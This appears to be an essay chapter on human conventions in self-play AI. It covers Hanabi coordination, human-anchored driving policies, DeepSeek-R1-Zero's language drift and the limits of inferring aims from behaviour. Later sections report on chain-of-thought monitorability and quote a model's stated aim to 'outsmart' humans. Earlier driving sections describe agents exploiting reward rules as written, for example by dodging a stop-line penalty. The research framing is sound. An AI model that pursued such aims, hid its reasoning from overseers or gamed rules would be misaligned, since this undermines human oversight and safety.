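Diplodocus depends on records of human games. Other researchers have tried to do without such records by training programs to avoid any convention that a stranger could not work out.

Their usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team tries to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited supply of hints. To give one, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that does not fit, and the game ends when it has lost three.

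*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains its method with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so programs from separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

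Other-Play leads a program to this choice by shuffling labels. During training, each copy plays with its own random relabelling of anything interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine equal levers or the colours in Hanabi. A plan like "always pull the third lever" then fails, while "pull the lever with the 0.9 reward" still works.

In Hanabi, a standard self-play program scored 23.97 with itself but 2.52 with programs from other training runs. An extra training task, in which the program predicts which of its cards are playable, raised the score across runs to 17.65, and adding Other-Play raised it to 22.07. Twenty people recruited from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The study was small, but the Other-Play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

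Other-Play helps strangers coordinate only when one option stands out from the others. In the corridor, left and right are interchangeable, so two strangers who use Other-Play can do no better than choose at random and score 0.5 on average. To do better, a program has to observe which side people use, and even a little observation may help a lot. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes earlier work in which examples of a group's behaviour widened the range of starting points from which self-play reached the group's convention.

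Other-Play also leaves some secret codes intact. One program used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that doesn't change however the colours are relabelled. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the approach to equivalences beyond relabelling.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Programs trained by self-play use the light and score 10 with themselves. But about half the training runs use "on" for a cat and half for a dog, so programs from different runs average roughly 0 together. If Alice removes the barrier instead, she scores 5 with any sensible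 partner.

A program trained by off-belief learning interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but assumes the partner will play well from now on. The program learns to remove the barrier because a light switched on at random gives no information about the pet, while an open barrier makes the pet visible whatever the reason for opening it.

In Hanabi, this first level of training produced programs without conventions. They scored 20.92 when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with programs from other training runs. The researchers then repeated the training, with each new level interpreting past actions as if the level below had chosen them. The fourth level scored 24.10 with itself and 23.76 across runs, so conventions added only about three points for these programs. With a clone of human play as the partner, the first level scored 13.56,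 the fourth 16.76 and Other-Play 8.55. These scores may be low partly because the clone is not a strong player. It scored 17.46 with copies of itself in three-player games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) returns to human data and applies piKL to Hanabi, with such a clone as the permanent anchor.

### Where human and machine conventions differ

Language models are trained on text describing many human conventions, but this does not help them where people never settled on one. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models played the game with the cat and the dog. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, decided that a light would usually mean a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, assumed the "natural convention" was that a light means a dog. When the researchers gave both models the same written principles of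 coordination, the models consistently removed the barrier. Greater capability did not reliably help, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

Low scores between strangers show that their conventions clash, but not what the conventions are. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures conventions in Hanabi more directly. Suppose the hints and the visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which are playable. Based only on the literal information, playing the card has a 5 in 8 chance of failure. If players fail much less often on such cards, they probably inferred more from their partners' choice of hints than the hints literally meant. The "convention gap" is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

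Among pairs of people on a public Hanabi site, the literal prediction was a 31.4% failure rate, but the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. For programs trained by off-belief learning, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. A partner who simply hints at useful cards also produces a positive gap, so the gap alone does not prove that players share a convention.

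Changing the partner gives better evidence. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed games between people and three rule-based programs, with the program drawn at random for each game. If hints were taken literally, the cards people played had a similar predicted failure rate with each program, from 38% to 41%. But people failed 14.4% of the time with a program that chose and interpreted hints according to what they were meant to achieve, and 34.4% of the time with one that did not. The difference between human and program partners was largest for cards that no hint had pointed to. Pairs of people failed on 22.3% of these cards, against a literal prediction of 68.5%, while people playing with a program failed on 84.3%, against a prediction of 72.2%. The people in the human pairs were not the same people who played with programs, and the two groups probably differed in experience, so the partner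 may not explain the whole difference.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026) broke the gap down by situation in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*. People and fifth-level programs share the most common convention, which is to play a card as soon as the partner has pointed out its colour. For this convention, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for the programs. When the researchers stopped the programs from playing a card right after such a hint, the programs' average score fell by only about two points, from 24.10 to 22.07, because they often played the card later. As Lewis's account would suggest, a slightly different rule worked nearly as well.

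The biggest difference was in a move players call the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. In the clearest cases, people immediately played a card that no hint had pointed to. Going by the literal meaning of the hints alone, these plays would fail 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time. Fifth-level programs almost never make these plays. Many people on the site learn the finesse from a published guide, so these figures describe trained players, not people in general.

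The programs averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52, so greater skill does not explain why people use the finesse and the programs do not. Playing the unhinted card is safe when both players know the finesse, but it is usually an error with a partner who has never heard of it. A designer who looked only at the averages might miss this and conclude that the finesse is a human error. A program that did not know the finesse would then misunderstand some hints from people who use it.

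## Driving: how much human data keeps a self-taught driver compatible with people

Drivers have their own destinations but must coordinate with one another on the way. Self-play can therefore produce cars that coordinate with copies of themselves by rules no person follows, much as DORA did in Diplomacy. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving data it takes to prevent this. Their simulated cars yielded more at intersections after training with 30 minutes of such data.

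### Self-play with a small human anchor

The researchers used nine-second traffic recordings published by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each recording provides a road map, the starting positions of up to 32 road users, and a destination for each. In the simulator, a car scores +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward does not depend on lanes, speed or the distance to other cars. One neural network controls every road user and trains for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving.

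Before self-play begins, the researchers train an anchor policy to imitate 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of human driving. They then freeze it and penalise the self-play network for straying from it. For comparison, they also train a network without the penalty, though it still depends a little on people because its training scenes use starting positions and destinations from real trips. With the 30-minute anchor, increasing the number of different scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 14% to 0.7%.

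### The direction of the penalty

In Diplomacy, piKL gives the learner a penalty of Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)), where π is the learner's policy and τ is the anchor's. This penalty is large when the learner does something that people almost never do. For driving, Cornelisse and colleagues swap the two policies and use Σ τ(a)·log(τ(a)/π(a)), which is large when the learner stops doing something that people often do.

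For a single choice, the best policy under the driving penalty is

π(a) = λ·τ(a) / (m − Q(a))

where Q(a) is the expected reward and m is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose again that people follow a habit 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, with λ = 0.1. The table shows how often the learner keeps the habit.

| Reward lost through the habit | Diplomacy penalty | Driving penalty |
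|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 9% |

The two penalties have similar effects on habits that lose little reward, but the driving penalty leaves the learner with a small chance of repeating habits that lose a lot, including serious mistakes. It also penalises new actions far less. A learner that spends half its time on an action the anchor never takes incurs a penalty of only λ·log(2), about 0.07, while the Diplomacy penalty would be infinite. This helps when the anchor is built from little data, because 30 minutes of driving cannot contain every sensible manoeuvre.

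A real drive involves dozens of choices in a row, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. In practice the difference may be modest. *SPACeR* tested both directions on a similar method, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

### Results among replayed drivers

The main test used 10,000 new scenes. The network controlled one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle.

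| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. More data made no clear difference, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. SMART, the imitation system in the last row, needed far more data because it had to learn from recordings both how people drive and how to avoid a crash. When it was trained on 30 minutes of data, 12.5% of its drives ended in an at-fault collision.

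However, the share of trips that went entirely well barely changed with 30 minutes of data, because the car left the road more than twice as often. The recordings may be partly responsible. When the researchers replayed them exactly, the simulator counted 0.8% of the human drives as leaving the road, and 1.2% when they rounded the movements to the actions available to the network. The anchor may have picked up the same fault. In an earlier and much smaller experiment, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), cars also left the road more often with a human anchor (5.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% without one, over ten training runs).

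Collisions that were not the car's fault also rose, from 0.6% with no human data to 2.5% with 10 minutes and 1.3% with 30 minutes. A likely reason is that cars with an anchor drive more slowly, and a replayed driver coming up from behind does not brake for them.

### Driving style

The cars trained without human data finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the cars with an anchor. Speed was not an explicit goal, but the training method reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so an arrival after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and an arrival after 64 steps is worth 0.53. This favors arriving as soon as possible, whereas people usually want to arrive on time.

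The appendix compares the cars' positions with those of the human drivers in the same scenes. Without human data, a car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver along the route, and 2.4 metres to one side. With 30 minutes of human data, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres, so the anchor changed the cars' pace more than their path. It also made collisions milder. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

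### Traffic that reacts

Replayed drivers represent people poorly because they never brake, swerve or wait for anyone. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often, with the other cars following a standard formula for keeping a safe gap.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, reacting traffic |
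|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Once the traffic reacts, the benefit of 3 hours of data disappears and the benefit of 30 minutes is small, given margins of error of up to half a percentage point. Only the 30-hour anchor keeps a clear advantage. The imitation system also caught up in the hard scenes with replayed traffic, at 2.7%.

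In another experiment, cars trained directly among replayed drivers had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the ordinary scenes, a lower rate than any in the main test. But they did worse when surrounded by copies of themselves. A car can evidently score well among replays by adapting to traffic that never responds, which is a different skill from cooperating with people. The formula-driven cars aren't people either, so it is still unknown how well any of these cars would cooperate with human drivers.

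### GIGAFLOW: naming what to keep

Designers can also write the human patterns they want into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a simulator, GIGAFLOW, in which cars drove 1.6 billion km without human driving data. The reward has nine terms. Cars gain reward for reaching goals, making progress and keeping to their lane in the right direction, and lose it for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and taking time while in motion.

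Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for most of these terms, and the network takes the weights of the driver it controls as input. This lets a single network learn both cautious and reckless styles, and the designers can select a cautious one afterwards. In a test on 44,097 recorded scenes with reacting traffic, the car had 187 collisions. The researchers reviewed them and judged that five were both avoidable and the car's fault.

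The reward does not include following distance, but the training traffic makes it worthwhile for cars to keep one. Up to 10% of the drivers brake sharply at random moments, and up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles. The designers in effect added human errors to the traffic so that human caution would be rewarded. They also had to limit red lights to 10 seconds during training, because longer waits would have made running the lights worthwhile.

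A later attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu shows more clearly what happens to the patterns that designers do not name. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave their cars no reward for yielding at a side road. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without following the human convention about who goes first. A person driving on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might well drive into it.

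Writing a rule for a driving pattern does not guarantee that the car will keep to the pattern, because the car only has to satisfy the rule as written. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. In 16% of the 110 violations they reviewed, the car had steered into the oncoming lane to get round the end of the line. Their network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, so some of these failures may disappear with scale. But they also report that they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

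### SPACeR: a large model of human driving

*SPACeR* uses much more human data. Its reference model learned to imitate drivers from about 500,000 scenes and takes all the traffic in a scene as input, while each car observes only its surroundings. During self-play, cars receive a reward for actions that are likely under the reference model and a KL penalty computed in the same direction as in the Diplomacy work.

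The researchers measured realism with Waymo's benchmark, which compares simulated driving with recordings. The score rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, close to the reference model's 0.766. The KL penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching a goal did not make the cars less realistic. Without that reward, the model of human driving influences where the car goes as well as how it drives.

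The reference model did not have to be good. A tiny one that scored only 0.64 still produced cars that scored 0.73. On the same benchmark, Cornelisse and colleagues found that 30 minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 and that more data did not raise it further. Both results suggest that self-play needs only a rough picture of human driving to choose among styles that the reward treats as equally good. A rough picture may be enough for common conventions, but it will give little guidance in situations it hardly covers.

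*TerraZero* (2026), which describes a competing system trained without demonstrations, criticises *SPACeR* for requiring a separate reference model to be maintained. It also objects that the method in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* ties cars to recorded human behaviour instead of letting them explore freely beyond it. This is a drawback when the recorded behaviour is a mistake, but the method is meant to keep cars close to human conventions.

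### Speeding, tailgating and courtesy

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, defines human-like driving as "blending in", behaving in a way that is statistically consistent with human drivers. The definition rests on the assumption that cars that blend in will cope better on real roads. That assumption is reasonable for driving conventions, but by this definition a car that tailgates as often as people do is more human-like than one that never tailgates.

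Waymo's benchmark has this weakness too. *SPACeR* shows that in some recordings, sensor noise makes two cars appear to collide, and the benchmark then lowers the scores of simulated cars that drive safely. The benchmark also gave a lower score to a simulated car that stayed on the road where the recorded one had hit the edge. A high realism score is therefore no evidence that a system has kept the good habits and dropped the bad ones.

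A human anchor cannot separate human errors from human values by itself, because the penalty depends only on how often people do something. That leaves the task to the reward, which does remove gross errors. The 30-minute anchor completed 37% of its trips without a mishap when it drove alone, against 96.8% for the car trained with it. Tailgating is harder to remove, since it seldom causes a crash among copies of the car that brake predictably. The reward also favours some bad habits over courteous ones, because speeding brings the reward sooner and letting someone else go first delays it.

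Cornelisse and colleagues made part of the distinction between human errors and values before training began, by fitting their anchors only to drives by the expert at the wheel of Waymo's own vehicle. The recordings of other cars were noisier, and the researchers had "no guarantees about the driving quality of the surrounding humans". Their choice assumes that Waymo's drivers drive as people should. The reference model in *SPACeR* predicts the movements of everyone in the scene, so it has probably learned ordinary drivers' bad habits along with their courtesy.

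GIGAFLOW's designers can rule out a bad habit if they can define it. Their simulator caps each vehicle's speed. In one benchmark, the car scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping to the speed limit and 93.8 for staying far enough from a potential collision. Courtesy is harder to define, and none of the nine terms refers to it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights after training to match "an ideal logged driver", but someone would still have to choose that driver.

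The evidence that the anchored cars are more considerate comes mainly from videos of their driving. Neither Cornelisse and colleagues nor *SPACeR* reports how often their cars speed or tailgate. To test whether an anchor passes on bad habits, researchers could fit one anchor to Waymo's drivers and another to the surrounding traffic, then count how often the cars trained with each one speed or tailgate after self-play.

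## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: is readable reasoning a human habit or something people want?

A self-driving car has to fit in with other drivers all the time, but a language model working through a maths problem only has to fit in with people when someone reads what it wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with a reward that didn't depend on how readable its reasoning was. The model became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then built a second model, R1, whose reasoning people could read.

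### Training on answers alone

Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero started with a great deal of human data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a base model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly Chinese and English text from web pages and e-books. This text included a lot of mathematics and code, so it contained many examples of written reasoning. The researchers skipped the usual next step, which is to train the model to imitate worked solutions. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out of their written solutions how they checked and reconsidered them.

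DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Neither depended on what the reasoning said.

The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm compared each response's reward r with the others:

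A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the correct answer. The correct ones get A = 1.73 and the wrong ones get A = −0.58. Training makes the whole text of a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A correct response that changes language halfway through therefore gets the same boost as one that stays in English.

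The method's KL penalty did little to keep the model close to human writing. Its weight was only 0.001, and over the 10,400 steps of training, the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

On the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. Responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Training had therefore strengthened the human pattern of going back over one's work but did nothing to protect the pattern of keeping to one language.

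### How DeepSeek made the reasoning readable

DeepSeek made the repair mainly for commercial reasons, since it wanted a product that people would find pleasant to use. The researchers collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero solve them, and kept the solutions that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another DeepSeek model then rewrote more of it in the same style, translating it into the language of the question where necessary, and people checked the results.

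The researchers trained the base model to imitate these examples, then applied reinforcement learning again with an extra reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

They added this directly to the rest of the reward. A model that writes a fifth of its reasoning in the other language loses 0.2. A correct maths answer is worth 1, so switching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. This strongly encourages the model to use one language, but it does not measure readability, because nonsense in English gets the full language reward if the question was in English.

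Further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, which also covered writing and general questions, produced the final R1. The table shows scores at four stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
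| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Competitive programming (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The scores drop in the second column because that model had been trained to imitate a small set of examples and had not yet been through reinforcement learning, not because its reasoning was readable. The final scores can't show whether readability lowers performance either, because R1 differed from R1-Zero in many ways at once.

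In a separate experiment in the supplement, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model, of 7 billion parameters, with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its maths score was comparable, and its coding score was slightly lower. The mixing evidently contributed little to the maths and spread mainly because nothing discouraged it. The experiment covered only one small model, one maths test and one coding test, so the reward's effect on scores could be different in a larger model or on harder problems.

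DeepSeek kept the reward despite the loss, saying it "aligns with human preferences". This is plausible, though the paper's preference benchmarks do not test it. R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on both (87.6 against 24.7, and 92.3 against 53.6), but the judge was another language model and was given only the final summary, not the reasoning.

### The theory of language drift

The cost would matter more if it were unavoidable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that it is, at least in principle. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the kind of training that R1-Zero received.) They define language drift as the distance between the model's writing and human writing:

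drift = average over questions x of Σ H(z, y | x) · log( H(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) )

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning and y is the answer. H is the probability that people would write this reasoning and answer in response to x, and π is the probability that the model would. This KL divergence has the same direction as the penalty for self-taught cars, so it is large when the model stops writing things that people often write.

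The paper proves three theorems about this quantity. The first is that reinforcement learning on answers alone permits unlimited drift. For example, the original model can be mixed with a second model that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the text that people would be least likely to write. As the second model's weight increases, the expected reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer, but the drift grows without limit. The second theorem is that drift has an upper limit when a model learns by imitation, because the examples keep the model near a fixed target.

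According to the third theorem, any cap on drift also caps the expected reward, and loosening the cap always allows a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, that texts have a limited length, and that for every question some answers are likelier to be correct than others. It also assumes that people have some chance, however small, of writing any possible text, including every wrong answer. A model that maximises its reward never gives a wrong answer, so it assigns zero probability to texts people might write, which makes its drift infinite.

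Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 40%. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do, and only its answers change.

| Model's chance of the correct answer | Drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 |
| 100% | infinite |

The reasoning is as readable in the last row as in the first. The model has "drifted" only because it no longer makes a human mistake. By this definition, losing a human error and losing a human way of writing both count as language drift, so the theorem cannot show that readability itself lowers the reward.

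Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model kept to typical human reasoning on a problem most people get wrong, it would write faulty reasoning followed by a correct answer, and its words would no longer mean what they used to. But a model could also write, in plain English, sound reasoning that few people would have found. The model would then score high on drift even though a reader could follow every step.

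They point out that the theorem also does not determine how much a cap would reduce reward. In the example, capping drift at 1.18 lowers accuracy by one percentage point. They did not test this theorem experimentally.

### Drift in small models

Their experiments instead examine when drift occurs in practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Each model learned either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions, with five runs of each.

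Since nobody can compute the full distribution of human writing, they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models then guessed the final answer without seeing the question. A guess succeeded if it matched the first model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

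In the table, a negative legibility difference means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation. The comparison uses versions of each model with similar accuracy.

| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
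| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often carried on after its answer and invented new questions, so it mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. This fits the results, but Qwen is the only model in the comparison that could already solve most of the problems, and it may differ from the others in unrelated ways.

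The test also counts some readable text as hard to follow. In the published examples, Llama often restates the facts of the question one by one before using them. A person would easily understand this, but it means a reader can only guess the answer later. Some examples do use words oddly. In a problem about taking a dog to the groomer, Llama calls the $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog" and still reaches the correct answer.

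Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following one another than models trained by imitation did. This resembles the two runs of DORA that played Diplomacy badly together, and suggests that each run developed its own habits. But the models trained by imitation had an advantage, because they had all learned from the same written solutions.

### A model that writes its own problems

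R1-Zero still relied on people for its problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that reliance in *Absolute Zero*, which they present as a step towards the "era of experience" that Silver wants. Their model invents short Python programs, then tries to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers.

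The model earns one reward for solving a problem correctly and another for proposing a useful one. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt fails. This favours problems that are hard but that it can sometimes solve. For example, proposing a problem that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, compared with 0.25 for one that it solves three quarters of the time.

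This method took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on human text and code and raised its average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. Its overall average was then 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people.

No person had to read the programs during training, yet the model often put comments in them, which are notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores when it runs the code. To make the problems harder, Zhao and colleagues tried deleting the comments before the model attempted a solution. Performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had carried hints from the model as proposer to the model as solver, which made some otherwise impossible problems solvable.

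Ordinary language was therefore useful even with no human reader, but that doesn't show it is the best possible language for a machine. A model trained on human text played both roles, so human wording was already familiar in each. A private code might have worked as well once the model had learned to use it in both roles.

### The case for letting the wording change

Writing in one language, in steps a reader can follow, is largely a convention between writer and reader. During training, R1-Zero's reward depended on its own ability to follow its reasoning, but not on anyone else's. If it could follow a mixture of Chinese and English, it had no more reason to write like a textbook than AlphaZero had to play like one. Bilingual people also switch languages, so the mixing is not especially alien, and Sullivan and Koller doubt whether it counts as genuine drift.

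Insisting on human wording might also limit what a model can work out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". The strongest evidence comes from two studies that Sullivan and Koller cite. Jose (2025) found that advanced models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense, and that removing them considerably harms performance. Zhu and colleagues (2026) compressed text into a form that language models could still read but people could not.

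The slight loss in coding is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The maths result and the deleted comments are evidence against it, because in those cases ordinary language did no measurable harm or even helped. R1 also kept checking its work as R1-Zero had, although the wording around the checks changed, so at least some of what R1-Zero had learned was separable from the way it wrote.

### The case for keeping it readable

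Training rewarded correct answers, but people wanted more than correctness. Someone who asks for help with a proof may want to understand it, and an unreadable derivation doesn't help them do that. Users also complain that newer models' prose is hard to read. Sullivan and Koller describe "Claudish-to-English" translators, which turn the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. One example turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The existence of such tools is better evidence that people prefer readable text than DeepSeek's benchmarks are, although it concerns what models write to users and not only their reasoning.

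People who check models have a different reason to want readable reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that it gives them a chance to notice an intent to misbehave before the model acts on it. They add that this method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose it through their training choices. In *Absolute Zero*, for example, a model trained from Llama wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This sentence does not establish that the model had such an aim, but the researchers could notice it and call for more oversight only because it was in English. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this kind of oversight is weakening. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), the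 institute's tests found that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

A style that pleases users can even make checking harder. DeepSeek gave R1 a first-person style because users find it more engaging, so R1 writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this may lead people to trust the model too much, since the style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices.

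A translation could satisfy many users. The model could reason in whatever way works best, and then it or another model could write a clear explanation, much as DeepSeek used a separate model to rewrite R1-Zero's solutions. But someone checking the model would need the original reasoning, because a translation that tidies it up may remove the passage that would have revealed a problem. The case for making the original reasoning readable, at some loss of performance, therefore rests mainly on the normative assumption that people should be able to check how a model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct.

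## A proof that behaviour alone cannot separate aims from mistakes

DeepSeek's researchers rewarded R1 for keeping to one language because they already believed that readers want this. They would not have learned this by collecting more human writing, since people might keep to one language out of a habit they would gladly drop. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem is general. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from that alone what the person wants.

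### A person as a planner and a reward function

The proof treats a person's policy π as the product of a reward function R, with values from −1 to 1, and a planner p. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if the planner turns that reward function into π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find the right p and R. Watching the person for longer would not help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise.

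Armstrong and Mindermann first show that π does not rule out any reward function. For any R, however strange, a planner that ignores R and always produces π is compatible with the person.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys milder versions of the problem that economists and computer scientists already knew about. Even if an observer knows that a person is Boltzmann-rational, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that always fits is the logarithm of the probability of each action. For someone who eats dessert on 90% of evenings, this reward is −0.11 for eating and −2.30 for skipping, and with β = 1 the Boltzmann formula turns these numbers back into 90% and 10%. An observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two sufficiently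 different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person plans, and without this knowledge more environments need not help.

### Dessert every evening

Suppose a woman eats dessert every evening. She may enjoy it and think it worth the calories, or she may want to lose weight but give in each time. Armstrong and Mindermann add three stranger explanations, which they call degenerate. An observer can construct all three for any policy.

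| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | What the planner does | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Produces "eat dessert" whatever the rewards are | Eats dessert |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Eats dessert |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Eats dessert |

The indifferent explanation is that she wants nothing and eats dessert anyway. The greedy one is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy one is that she hates dessert and makes the wrong choice every evening. An assistant would serve dessert if it accepted the greedy explanation and throw it away if it accepted the anti-greedy one.

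More detail about her behaviour does not show which explanation is right. Suppose she also asks her husband to hide the biscuits, which most people would take as a sign that she would rather not eat them. The greedy explanation still fits if it assigns a reward of 1 to asking him and another 1 to eating the biscuits when she finds them. The anti-greedy explanation also fits, with a reward of -1 for each.

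### What an assistant stands to lose

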